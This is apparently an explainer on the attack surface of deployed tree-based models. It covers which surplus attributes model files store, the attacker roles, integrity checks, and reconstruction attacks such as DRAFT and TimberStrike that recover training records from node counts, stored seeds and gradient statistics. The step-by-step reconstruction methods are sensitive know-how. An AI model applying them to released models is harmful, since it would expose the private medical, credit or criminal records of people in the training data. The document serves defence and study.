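# Reducing the attack surface of deployed tree-based models: exposed attributes, access control and integrity checks

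## What a deployed tree model contains and who can reach it

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction by running a record through a series of simple tests, such as whether a patient is younger than 60. Organisations use single trees, and more often ensembles of tens or hundreds of them, on tabular data such as medical records, credit histories and criminal records. After training a tree-based model, a team saves it as one file or a few, called the model artefact, and copies the artefact to where it will make predictions, such as a hospital server or a partner company's cloud account.

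The model file usually holds more information than prediction requires. Training libraries write statistics about the training records into it, and anyone who opens the file can read them. Anyone who can write to the file can change the model's predictions, and some file formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the model. The attack surface of a deployed model is everything an attacker can read, query or change in the model file, the service that uses it to answer queries, and the storage and software around both.

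### How trees, forests and boosted trees predict

*TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025), a study of what tree-based models leak about their training data, includes a worked example of a small tree trained on 15 records. Each record gives a person's age, body mass index (BMI) and a label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, which one can think of as a diagnosis. Age and BMI are the features, or input variables. The top node of the tree, its root, tests whether age is below 60. Records that pass go straight to a leaf, an end point with no further test. The rest go to a node that tests whether BMI is below 29, and from there to one of two more leaves. Seven training records ended in the under-60 leaf, all negative. Four ended in the leaf for people aged 60 or over with a BMI below 29, all positive. One positive and three negatives ended in the remaining leaf.

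To predict for a new person, a program follows the tree's splits to a leaf. A 66-year-old with a BMI of 31 lands in the mixed leaf, where a plain classification tree outputs either the share of positives among the leaf's training records, 0.25, or the majority class, negative. Prediction requires the 0.25 but not the number of training records it was calculated from, which is four here.

A random forest trains many trees and averages their outputs. If three trees gave a patient 0.25, 0.5 and 0.6, the forest would predict 0.45. Averaging only helps if the trees differ, so the training algorithm adds randomness. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways it does this. At each split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. With bagging, which many libraries switch on by default, each tree also gets its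 own training sample, drawn at random with replacement from the full set. With 15 records, each has about a 36% chance of being left out of a given tree's sample, while others appear two or three times.

Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of its trees. It starts from a constant base score (0.5 in the example), and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For a yes-or-no label, the running total is in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a total of 0, and a last step converts the total back into a probability. During training, each record with label *y* and current prediction *p* has a gradient *g* = *p* − *y*, which gives the size and direction of the error, and a Hessian *h* = *p*(1 − *p*), the second derivative of the loss function. If *G* is the sum of the gradients in a leaf and *H* is the sum of the Hessians, the leaf's output is −*η*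 × *G*/(*H* + *λ*). The learning rate *η* scales down every tree's contribution, and the constant *λ* pulls the outputs of small leaves towards zero. Di Gennaro and colleagues set *η* to 0.3 and *λ* to 1. For the first tree, every record has *p* = 0.5, so every *h* is 0.25, and *g* is 0.5 for a negative and −0.5 for a positive.

| Leaf | Negatives | Positives | *G* | *H* | Boosted output | Prediction after one tree |
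|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 60 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.75 | −0.38 | 0.41 |
| Age 60 or over, BMI below 29 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Age 60 or over, BMI 29 or over | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.46 |

One tree moves the predictions only a little way from 0.5, so boosted models need many trees. The next tree would start from the last column, where the only positive record in the mixed leaf has the largest error of all 15 records, 0.46 − 1 = −0.54. That record would therefore influence the next tree more than any other single record.

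### What the file stores

*Understanding the decision tree structure*, from scikit-learn's documentation, explains that this Python library stores a tree as parallel arrays in which position *i* describes node *i*. In the five-node example tree, node 0 is the root, node 1 is the under-60 leaf, node 2 is the BMI test, and nodes 3 and 4 are the leaves below it. The table lists what a library may record for each node. No single library stores every row. For instance, scikit-learn records impurity, while the boosting library XGBoost records Hessian sums.

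| Attribute | In the example tree | Does prediction use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature index | age at node 0, BMI at node 2 | Yes |
| Threshold | 60 and 29 | Yes |
| Child pointers | 0 leads to 1 and 2; 2 leads to 3 and 4 | Yes |
| Direction for missing values | left or right at each test | Yes, if a value is missing |
| Leaf output | 0, 1 and 0.25; if boosted, −0.38, 0.30 and −0.15 | Yes |
| Base score and type of loss | 0.5; log loss | Yes, in boosting |
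| Node counts | 15, 7, 8, 4, 4 | No |
| Class shares above the leaves | 5 of 15 positive, then 5 of 8 | No |
| Impurity | 0.44, 0, 0.47, 0, 0.38 | No |
| Split gain | 1.74 and 1.08 | No |
| Hessian sums | 3.75, 1.75, 2, 1, 1 | No |
| Feature names | "age", "BMI" | Only to match columns |
| Training settings | learning rate 0.3, *λ* = 1 | No |

Impurity here is the Gini index, the chance that two records drawn at random from a node, with replacement, have different labels. Split gain measures how much a split lowers the training loss. The training algorithm uses both to choose splits, and afterwards they only describe those choices. They are surplus attributes, meaning that deleting them would not change any prediction.

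XGBoost's own script for parsing model files groups a node's fields in nearly the same way. It lists the children, split feature, threshold and missing-value direction under "properties", and the Hessian sum, loss change (its name for split gain) and base weight (roughly the output a node would have if the tree stopped there) under "statistic". The properties also include a pointer to each node's parent, which prediction doesn't need because it only moves from root to leaf. Which fields are surplus also depends on the kind of model. According to XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO*, the boosting variant called "dart" keeps a separate array of tree weights instead of scaling the leaves, so prediction needs that array too. The file format described in the same document requires all three statistics for every tree, even if the recipient has no use for them.

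Node counts matter most for privacy, and a file can reveal them for each class without listing them directly. scikit-learn now stores the proportion of each class at a node and the number of training records there, and multiplying the two gives the class counts. In the library's own demonstration on the standard iris flower dataset, root proportions of 0.33, 0.304 and 0.366 become 37, 34 and 41 flowers. In the mixed leaf of the example tree, proportions of 0.75 and 0.25 and a count of 4 mean three negatives and one positive. Without the count, the same proportions could also mean 30 negatives and 10 positives.

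LightGBM supplies the number of training records at each node, while XGBoost supplies the Hessian sum, which Treelite, a library that reads tree models from several frameworks, describes as a proxy for that number. In the example tree, each record adds exactly 0.25 to the Hessian sum, so dividing the sum by 0.25 gives the exact count.

Whether the artefact contains the training settings depends on how the team saved it. XGBoost's ordinary save function writes the trees, a few model parameters and the objective (the type of loss). Saving the model with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, instead produces a memory snapshot, which also includes the training configuration so that an interrupted run can resume. The sample configuration in XGBoost's documentation includes the random seed, the method for building trees and the fraction of records sampled for each tree. The documentation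 recommends snapshots only for checkpoints, because their layout changes between versions. Distributing them also creates a privacy risk, because they disclose settings that recipients don't need for prediction. These include the learning rate and *λ*, two of the quantities in the formula that relates a leaf's output to its training records.

### Four attackers

An attacker with white-box access has the model's contents, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and would call someone who has the model but not the data a grey-box attacker. Ferry and colleagues use "white-box" more loosely, to mean complete knowledge of the model's parameters. Their sense is more useful here because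 an attacker who already had the training data would have no reason to reconstruct it.

**Someone who reads the file** has white-box access and may have obtained it legitimately. Ferry and colleagues consider an attacker who receives a finished forest, knows what values each feature can take and had no part in the training. The attacker in Di Gennaro and colleagues' study takes part in federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. This participant follows the protocol but studies the trees that arrive. The most ambitious attack is reconstruction, which tries to recover the training records from the model, for instance by fitting records to the node counts. In membership inference, a less ambitious attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. This can still cause harm if the training data came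 from, say, the patients of an addiction clinic. Testing for this risk is awkward because many existing methods require the tester to train several stand-in models, as Preen and Smith (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*.

**Someone who only queries** the model has black-box access, typically as a customer of a prediction service. This is a weaker position, but NIST lists membership inference, data reconstruction and model extraction among the attacks that query access can support. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or structure from its answers. If the service also explains its predictions, the explanations can expose private data too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists them with parameters and predictions as outputs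 that can put such data at risk.

**Someone who can replace the stored file** might be an insider, or an outsider with a stolen cloud password. NIST calls this power over a model's parameters "model control". If this person changes the example tree's threshold from 60 to 80, the model still loads and answers every query without an error message. But a 65-year-old with a BMI of 25 now falls into the leaf meant for people under 60, and the boosted prediction drops from 0.57 to 0.41. With a cut-off of 0.5, this changes the result from positive to negative.

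**Someone who supplies a file for others to load** can affect more than the model's predictions. NIST describes supply-chain attacks in which suppliers of model technology add malicious code to a model. Deserialising a pickle file, which means turning the stored file back into an object in memory, can run any code its maker put there. Plainer formats carry less risk, but the XGBoost project still tells users to load only JSON files that XGBoost produced, since others may cause crashes and "undefined behaviors".

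These roles overlap in practice. An account that can overwrite a file can often read it too, and an intruder who replaces a stored model with a pickle file containing hidden code is also acting as a supplier.

### What each countermeasure protects

The attackers threaten different properties of the artefact. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can learn what it contains. NIST notes that machine-learning researchers tend to call this "privacy" and to use the word for both the secrecy of the model and the exposure of its training data. Integrity means that the file has not changed since its maker finished it. Authenticity concerns who made it. Safety to load means that opening the file does nothing except produce a model.

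An artefact can have any of these properties without the others. A public model may be authentic and unchanged, yet anyone can read its node counts. Encrypting a file keeps outsiders from reading it but doesn't show who made it. A pickle file can come from a trusted colleague and arrive unaltered, but still run code that the colleague copied without checking it.

Hashes and digital signatures are cryptographic tools for checking a file's integrity and authenticity. A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from a file (32 bytes for the common SHA-256 method), and in practice it changes if any byte of the file changes. Moving the threshold from 60 to 80 would change the hash, and so would editing a Hessian sum, even though that edit leaves every prediction the same. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who replaces the model can also replace the hash stored next to it. The comparison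 is therefore only useful against a copy of the hash that the intruder cannot reach. A digital signature avoids this problem because producing one requires the maker's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who approved the file and that it is unchanged.

| Attacker | Countermeasures that could apply | Countermeasures that do not help |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the file | Leave out surplus attributes; check the model before release; serve queries instead of the file; restrict read access; train with differential privacy | Hashes and signatures |
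| Only queries | Limit the detail and number of answers; check the model before release; train with differential privacy | Leaving out surplus attributes |
| Replaces the stored file | Restrict write access; compare hashes; verify signatures; test predictions on known inputs | Differential privacy; leaving out surplus attributes |
| Supplies a file | Accept signatures only from trusted makers; use formats that cannot carry code; load in isolation | Restricting access to one's own storage |

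Deleting surplus attributes does not change a model's predictions, so it does not limit what someone who sees only those predictions can learn. A signature does not hide the model's contents from anyone who can read the file. It also gives little protection against a malicious supplier who signs with their own key, because that signature will verify. The recipient still has to decide whose keys to trust.

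Differential privacy is the only entry in the table with a mathematical guarantee about the training records themselves. The training procedure adds random noise, for example to the counts in the leaves, so that no single record can affect the released model very much. For any two training sets that differ in one record, and any set of possible models, the probability that training on one yields a model in that set is at most *e*^*ε* times the probability with the other. At *ε* = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1. At *ε* = 5 they can differ by a factor of about 148, which still satisfies the definition, but the guarantee is weak. When *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) was written, it was unclear whether such noise prevents leaks from forests. For federated boosted trees, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that noise weakened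 their reconstruction attack without stopping it, and that the models predicted significantly worse.

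## A random forest whose node counts reveal its training data

A node count is the number of training records that reached one point in one tree. A single count discloses little, but a forest can contain thousands of them, all describing the same records. Ferry and colleagues built an attack called DRAFT (Dataset Reconstruction Attack From Trained ensembles) that searches for a set of records consistent with every count. It needs only the tree structure, the class counts that scikit-learn stores by default and the values each feature can take.

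### How two trees constrain the same records

To illustrate the idea, Ferry and colleagues use four training records with four yes-or-no features and a class of 0 or 1.

| Record | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forest has two trees, each trained on all four records. The first tree cannot use f1, and the second cannot use f3. The next table shows one layout that fits this description. The attacker sees these leaves and counts but not the records above.

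| Tree | Tests on the way to the leaf | Class 0 count | Class 1 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f3 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | f3 = 0, f2 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | f3 = 0, f2 = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | f2 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | f2 = 0, f1 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | f2 = 0, f1 = 1, f4 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | f2 = 0, f1 = 1, f4 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

In tree 1, one of the two class 1 records has f3 = 1, and the other has f3 = 0 and f2 = 1. In tree 2, exactly one class 1 record has f2 = 1, so the record with f3 = 1 must have f2 = 0. Tree 2 has only one leaf for a class 1 record with f2 = 0, and that leaf requires f1 = 1 and f4 = 1. The attacker now knows all four features of record D, although neither tree tests all of them.

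The same reasoning gives all of record B, three values of A and two of C. With 13 of the 16 feature values known, only eight of the 65,536 possible datasets remain. More trees narrow the choice further. Suppose a third tree splits on f4 at its root, with one record of each class on either side. B has f4 = 0, so A must have f4 = 1, and D has f4 = 1, so C must have f4 = 0. Only C's value for f1 is still unknown.

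Recovering the training data becomes much harder with 100 records, because a count gives the number of records that passed a series of tests but not which ones. If 3 of 50 class 1 records reached a leaf in one tree and 5 reached a leaf in another, the attacker has to work out how the two groups overlap, and do the same for every other pair of leaves.

### The constraint model

DRAFT hands this work to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of rules by ruling out impossible values and backtracking from dead ends. The file supplies *n*<sub>tvc</sub>, the number of class *c* records in leaf *v* of tree *t*. The solver has to find four sets of unknowns:

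- *x*<sub>ki</sub>, the value (0 or 1) of feature *i* in record *k*
- *z*<sub>kc</sub>, which is 1 if record *k* belongs to class *c* and 0 otherwise
- *y*<sub>tvkc</sub>, the number of times record *k* lands in leaf *v* of tree *t* as a member of class *c*
- *q*<sub>tkb</sub>, which is 1 if tree *t*'s training sample contains record *k* exactly *b* times

The rules connect these unknowns to the counts:

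1. Each record has exactly one class, so Σ<sub>c</sub> *z*<sub>kc</sub> = 1, and it counts only towards that class.
2. The records in each leaf add up to the stored count, so Σ<sub>k</sub> *y*<sub>tvkc</sub> = *n*<sub>tvc</sub>.
3. A record that lands in a leaf must pass every test on the path to it.
4. The number of times a record appears across a tree's leaves equals the number of times it is in that tree's sample.
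5. If several binary features encode one category, such as marital status, exactly one of them is 1.

Without bagging, every record appears once in every tree. The *q* values are then fixed, and the solver only has to find a dataset that obeys the rules. With bagging, many datasets fit the counts, so the solver looks for the most likely one. When a tree draws *N* records with replacement from a training set of *N*, a given record appears *b* times with probability

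*p*<sub>b</sub> = C(*N*, *b*) × (1/*N*)<sup>*b*</sup> × (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N* − *b*</sup>

where C(*N*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* draws out of *N*. For *N* = 100, this gives 0.37 for no appearances, 0.37 for one, 0.18 for two and 0.06 for three. The solver maximises Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> *q*<sub>tkb</sub> log *p*<sub>b</sub>, the log-likelihood of all the draws in all the trees. A leaf count of 3, for example, could come from three records that the tree used once each, or from one record that it used three times while leaving out the other two. The first explanation is about six times as likely. To keep the search manageable, the model allows at most seven appearances per tree, a limit that a given record exceeds with a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

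Ferry and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. They consider this a limited safeguard because modern solvers can handle many NP-hard problems in practice.

### What the attack recovered

They tested DRAFT on three public datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal offenders in Florida, Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and Default Credit describes credit card customers in Taiwan. They drew 100 training records at random from each dataset, trained scikit-learn forests of 1 to 100 trees, and repeated the process with five random seeds. They limited tree depth to between 2 and 10 levels or left it unlimited, the library's default. The solver had up to five hours per forest.

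They scored a reconstruction by pairing each recovered record with a real one so that the total mismatch was as small as possible, then measuring the share of binary values that differed. Guessing without seeing the forest already scores fairly well, because the pairing favours close matches and rule 5 excludes many wrong answers. The guessing errors in the table come from *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, which used the same prepared datasets and sample size. The other columns are for 100 trees with no depth limit.

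| Dataset | Binary features | Error when guessing | DRAFT error without bagging | Average time without bagging | Runs with bagging that found no solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 15 | 0.21 | 0 | 101 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| Adult | 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 196 seconds | 1 of 5 |
| Default Credit | 22 | 0.26 | 0 | 165 seconds | 4 of 5 |

Without bagging, the attack recovered every value of every record from the deepest forests in a few minutes. Very shallow trees leaked less, and beyond a certain point, adding more trees of depth 2 did not help the attack. Intermediate depths took the solver longest because the counts were too detailed for an easy solution but not detailed enough to rule out most candidates. With 100 trees of depth 4 on Default Credit, the solver took about 100 minutes on average.

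With bagging, the error fell as the forest grew and then levelled off above zero, with about 90–95% of the data recovered. Guessing recovers 74–79%, so the gain is smaller than it first appears, but the reconstruction still avoids most of the errors that guessing makes. Most of these runs hit the time limit before the solver could prove it had found the most likely dataset. The average errors exclude runs that found no solution, so the result for the largest Default Credit forests comes from a single run.

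Across all their experiments, Ferry and colleagues found no relationship between a forest's error on new data and the success of the DRAFT attack. In one test without bagging, a COMPAS forest trained on 25 records predicted correctly for only 56% of new people, yet DRAFT recovered its training set perfectly. Developers therefore cannot rely on the usual checks for overfitting to detect this risk.

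The samples were small, but the attack also worked on larger ones without bagging. DRAFT reconstructed 1,500 COMPAS records without error in about two hours on average. It also reconstructed 750 Adult records and 500 Default Credit records, with errors at or close to zero, before the problem became too large for the solver's Python interface. On COMPAS, the time grew roughly as *N*<sup>1.7</sup>. At that rate, all 7,206 records would take about 30 hours, but this extrapolates far beyond the tested range. With bagging, the solver struggled even with 100 records.

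When preparing the data, the team converted every feature to yes-or-no form and dropped some of the rarest to limit the number of features. Rare characteristics often make a person identifiable, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the attack recovers them. For numerical features, DRAFT can only place a value between two neighbouring thresholds. If a forest splits age at 60 and 66 and nowhere between, the attack reports 63 for everyone in that range. Deeper forests have more thresholds, so the intervals are narrower.

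### Why bagging protects

The levelling-off could mean that a bagged forest doesn't contain the missing information, or that the information is there but hard to extract. To find out which, Ferry and colleagues gave the solver the true training records and had it find the most likely assignment of those records to leaves. They kept only the assignment and worked out which feature values it implied. Where it left a value open, they filled in the wrong one. Even so, the error came close to zero as the number of trees grew.

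The forest therefore contains the information, but the attacker doesn't know which records each tree used or how often. With a good assignment of records and their counts to trees, reconstruction error came close to zero even for forests of depth 2, although it never did for such shallow forests trained without bagging. Ferry and colleagues suggest that bagged trees differ more from one another, and that each contains extra detail about the records its sample included several times.

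The protection from bagging also depends on what the attacker already knows. Ferry and colleagues revealed the true values of some features for every record, as if the attacker had obtained ages and postcodes from a public register. The error on the remaining features fell as they revealed more. Revealing some complete records hardly reduced the error on the others. They connect this to earlier theoretical work showing that bagging provides a weak form of differential privacy, which limits the influence of individual records but does not protect whole columns.

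### Stored seeds can undo the protection

A fitted scikit-learn forest contains enough information to repeat the random draws that selected each tree's training records. In scikit-learn 1.7.2, each tree stores the integer seed used to draw its sample, and the forest stores the number of training records and the size of each sample. A built-in property, `estimators_samples_`, uses these numbers to repeat the draws and returns the positions of the records that each tree used. It does not need the training data, so anyone who loads the complete forest from a pickle file can use it.

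The result might be that tree 1 used record 17 twice and record 18 not at all. This information fixes every *q*<sub>tkb</sub> in DRAFT's model, so the attacker no longer has to guess the draws and only has to find a dataset that fits the counts, as in the case without bagging. It doesn't reveal any feature values or which leaf a record reached.

The draws also help recover the labels. The class 1 count at the root of each tree equals the number of times the tree used class 1 records. If tree 1 used record 17 twice and record 20 once, its class 1 count is 2*z*<sub>17</sub> + *z*<sub>20</sub> + …, where each *z* is 1 for a class 1 record and 0 for any other. A forest of 100 trees trained on 100 records gives 100 such equations for 100 unknown labels, and these equations usually have only one solution.

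DRAFT treats the draws as unknown, so it is uncertain how far the reconstruction error would fall if an attacker knew the seeds. The experiment with known leaf assignments suggests a large drop, but it gave the attack more information than the seeds would. Still, a team that relies on bagging for privacy should not ship the seeds with the forest.

If the user sets sample or class weights, the July 2026 version of scikit-learn stores more in the forest than older versions, keeping one value for every training record. A record's weight affects its chance of entering a tree's sample, so the library needs the weights to repeat the draws. If a hospital gives patients with a rare diagnosis ten times the weight of the others, an attacker can use the stored list to tell exactly which training records have the diagnosis, without looking at the node counts.

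Prediction uses neither the seeds nor these weights, so both are surplus attributes. Deleting only the individual trees' seeds is not enough, because the library derives them from the forest's `random_state` setting. If a developer set it to 42 for reproducibility, anyone who reads that value can regenerate every tree's seed. Deleting the setting as well reduces the risk, but an attacker can still try popular values such as 0 and 42 and check whether the resulting draws are compatible with the counts. An unpredictable seed, stored separately from the released model, prevents such guessing and still lets the developer reproduce the training.

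### Would deleting the counts stop the attack?

Deleting the counts above the leaves doesn't hide them, because each one is the sum of the counts in the two nodes below it. In the 15-record tree from the previous section, the leaf counts are 7, 4 and 4. Adding the two 4s recovers the deleted 8, and adding the 7 to that recovers the deleted 15. DRAFT's rules use only the leaf counts, so the deletion doesn't affect them.

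Deleting the leaf counts as well removes some information, but prediction still needs each leaf's output. In a fully grown tree, most leaves contain records of only one class. An output of "100% class 1" means that at least one class 1 record reached the leaf and no records of any other class did. An attacker who also knows the size of the training set can sometimes recover the counts from these outputs.

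In the four-record example, an attacker can recover every count that the developer deleted. Since tree 2 has four leaves and the training set has four records, each leaf must contain exactly one. Two of those leaves predict class 0 and two predict class 1, so there are two records of each class. Tree 1 has a single class 0 leaf, which must contain both class 0 records, and its two class 1 leaves must have one record each.

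This is an extreme case, because one tree has as many leaves as there are records. In a larger forest, many leaves would contain several records, and the attacker would know only a minimum number of records for each. If the file stores class proportions, leaves with mixed classes can give further clues, since a share of 0.25 means the number of records is a multiple of four. The splits also give clues, because the training algorithm picks the best one among the features it considers. Ferry and colleagues therefore suggest ruling out any candidate dataset in which a different split would have scored better. DRAFT does not yet do this, and random feature selection would make it harder, because the attacker doesn't know which features the algorithm considered at each node.

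Nobody appears to have measured how much of a training set an attacker could recover without leaf counts. Ferry and colleagues left the question open in 2024. According to the later study of differentially private forests, attacking models whose leaves store only a majority label would need a different objective and more unknowns, but the study includes no test of such an attack. Vidal and Ferry describe none in their July 2026 survey.

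Deleting the counts is therefore a sensible precaution that does not reduce accuracy, but it does not guarantee protection. It also helps only with copies the developer has not yet released. If a partner already has last year's file with the counts, removing them from this year's version does not protect people whose records were in both training sets. Vidal and Ferry warn that releasing several models trained on the same data increases the risk. Boosted models need separate treatment because their Hessian sums can reveal much the same information as node counts.

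### Adding noise to the counts

A developer can keep the leaf counts but add noise to make them differentially private. Gorgé and colleagues tested this defence in 2025 with an attack that extends DRAFT. Their forests follow a 2012 design in which the algorithm chooses all splits at random, without using the data, and every tree uses every record. The leaf counts are therefore the only part of the forest that depends on the training data and needs noise.

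The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. Its scale is *T*/*ε*, where *T* is the number of trees and *ε* is the privacy budget; a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The trees have to share the budget because each one releases information about the same people. With ten trees and *ε* = 1, the scale is 10, so a typical count is off by about 10. If 100 training records are spread over the 32 leaves of a full depth-5 tree, the average true count is only about three, so a single noisy count is almost useless on its own.

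The attack combines hundreds of noisy counts. It treats each true count as an unknown and defines the noise as the published count minus the true one. It then searches for the dataset that makes the total noise most likely, subject to DRAFT's rules about records and paths. Gorgé and colleagues assume that the attacker knows *ε*, since organisations usually publish it.

The experiments used the same three datasets, with 100 training records and five random seeds. The forests had 1 to 30 trees with depths of 3, 5 or 7. The budget ranged from 0.1 to 30, and the solver ran for up to two hours per forest. The table shows the average share of wrong values for COMPAS with trees of depth 5; guessing gives 0.21.

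| Trees | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 5 | *ε* = 10 | *ε* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

At *ε* = 0.1, the attack did no better than guessing, and often did worse because the noise was misleading. At *ε* = 5, with a forest of ten trees, it made two thirds fewer errors than guessing. Unlike in forests without noise, adding trees often made the attack harder, because splitting the budget among more trees makes every count noisier. Deeper trees could have a similar effect, since they spread the same records over more leaves. With ten trees and *ε* = 1, increasing the depth from 5 to 7 raised the attack's error from 0.16 to 0.25.

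The noise that stopped the attack also tended to ruin the predictions. Gorgé and colleagues conclude that the only forests fully resistant to the attack were no better than a constant classifier, which always predicts the most common answer. In their detailed results, however, a few single trees and forests of 20 or 30 trees beat the constant classifier without giving the attacker an advantage. Medium-sized forests were usually the worst compromise, with enough different trees to help the attacker but too little noise to stop the attack.

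These results may not apply directly to larger deployments. The accuracy figures come from the training records, and 100 records is a hard case for differential privacy. The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the training set, so an error of 10 overwhelms the count in a leaf with three records but hardly matters in a leaf with 3,000. Gorgé and colleagues report that training on more than 100 records did not make their forests generalise better, but they ran the attack only on forests trained on 100.

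The comparison with guessing also makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because the guesses don't account for how common each feature value is. If 90% of people in a dataset have no prior convictions, an attacker could beat guessing by learning that fact alone, without discovering anything about a particular person. Differential privacy allows a model to reveal such overall patterns. They may explain part of the modest gain at *ε* = 1, but they are a less plausible explanation for errors of 0.05 or 0.06 and cannot explain DRAFT's perfect reconstructions of forests without noise.

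Gorgé and colleagues advise developers to choose the number of trees, their depth and the privacy budget together, and not to treat a small *ε* as enough evidence of safety. Keeping the size of the training set secret gives little protection. When they withheld it from the attack, the error for ten trees of depth 5 trained on COMPAS at *ε* = 5 rose only from 0.07 to 0.09. They also recommend running several reconstruction attacks on a model before releasing it, although a model that resists them might still leak to an attacker with more solver time or more background knowledge.

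## A shared XGBoost model whose gradient statistics reveal its training data

In federated learning, each organisation uses its own records to compute updates to a shared model. A central server combines the updates and sends the result back to all the organisations.

With boosted trees, participants share either finished trees or the gradient statistics needed to build them. Di Gennaro and colleagues showed that a single participant can use these updates to approximately reconstruct the others' training data. Their attack, TimberStrike, starts from the Hessian sums of the first tree.

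Chatel, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, had already reviewed 103 papers on privacy-preserving ways to train trees jointly and found that the efficient methods often leaked some information. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe their attack as the first reconstruction attack on "horizontal" federated trees, in which participants hold the same features for different people, as hospitals in different cities might.

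Several federated systems encrypt the updates, or mask them so that the server sees only their total. These measures protect participants from the server but not from TimberStrike, because the attacker is a participant and receives the combined result in readable form.

### Counting records and labels in the first tree

The first tree is the easiest to work backwards from because every record starts with the same prediction, the base score *b*. With log loss, each record then has a Hessian of *b*(1 − *b*). A leaf with *n* records has the Hessian sum *H* = *n* × *b*(1 − *b*), so

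*n* = *H*/(*b*(1 − *b*))

The labels follow from the leaf's output, *v* = −*η* × *G*/(*H* + *λ*). An attacker who knows the learning rate *η* and the constant *λ* can rearrange this to get the gradient sum:

*G* = −(*v*/*η*) × (*H* + *λ*)

Each negative record contributes *b* to *G*, and each positive record contributes *b* − 1. If *n*<sub>1</sub> of the *n* records are positive, then *G* = *nb* − *n*<sub>1</sub>, so *n*<sub>1</sub> = *nb* − *G*.

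The table applies these steps to the 15-record example tree, with *b* = 0.5, *η* = 0.3 and *λ* = 1. The attacker receives the second and third columns.

| Leaf | *H* | *v* | Records, *H*/0.25 | *G* | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 60 | 1.75 | −0.382 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Age 60 or over, BMI below 29 | 1 | 0.30 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Age 60 or over, BMI 29 or over | 1 | −0.15 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

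The attacker can now write down 15 records with correct labels. For example, seven are negatives under 60 with an unknown BMI, and four are positives aged 60 or over with a BMI below 29. This takes a few divisions, whereas the DRAFT attack on random forests needs a solver from the start. The ranges are wide here because the tree has only two tests. A tree of depth 8 can have up to 256 leaves, and its longer paths narrow the ranges further.

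### Narrowing the ranges with later trees

After the first tree, the records no longer share one prediction. In the example, their predictions become 0.41, 0.57 or 0.46, depending on the leaf, and their Hessians become 0.241, 0.244 and 0.249. Dividing a Hessian sum by a single number therefore no longer gives an exact count of records.

For each later tree, TimberStrike uses a solver to place every reconstructed record *i* in exactly one leaf *j*. The variable *x*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the record goes there and 0 otherwise. The solver looks for the placement that minimises

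Σ<sub>j</sub> [(Σ<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>ij</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub> − *G*<sub>j</sub>)² + (Σ<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>ij</sub>*h*<sub>i</sub> − *H*<sub>j</sub>)²]

where *g*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>i</sub> are the record's own gradient and Hessian. A record may go only to leaves that fit the feature ranges already found for it.

Suppose a second tree has a leaf for people aged 70 or over, with *G* ≈ −0.07 and *H* ≈ 0.50. The value of *H* suggests that the leaf holds two records. One negative and one positive record from the earlier mixed leaf have gradients of 0.463 and −0.537, and their sum is closer to *G* than that of any other pair. The attacker concludes that these two people are at least 70, then updates every record's prediction and moves on to the next tree.

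In the worst case, the solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of records and leaves. Di Gennaro and colleagues limited the solver to 10 minutes per tree, on a machine with an Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory.

### Five ways of sharing boosted trees

They attacked five federated systems, which differ in what each participant gets to see.

- In FedXGBllr, every participant first trains a complete XGBoost model alone, and the server passes all of these models to everyone. A small neural network then learns how much weight each tree should have.
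- In the bagging mode of Flower, a federated learning framework, each participant adds a tree to the shared model in every round. (The name comes from the sampling method used in random forests, but this mode does not itself draw records at random with replacement.)
- In Flower's cyclic mode, participants take turns adding trees.
- In NVFlare, made by the chip company NVIDIA, participants send histograms of their gradients and Hessians. The server adds them up and returns the totals, from which each participant works out the next split.
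- FedTree also adds up histograms, but its server chooses the split and sends it out along with the node's *G* and *H*.

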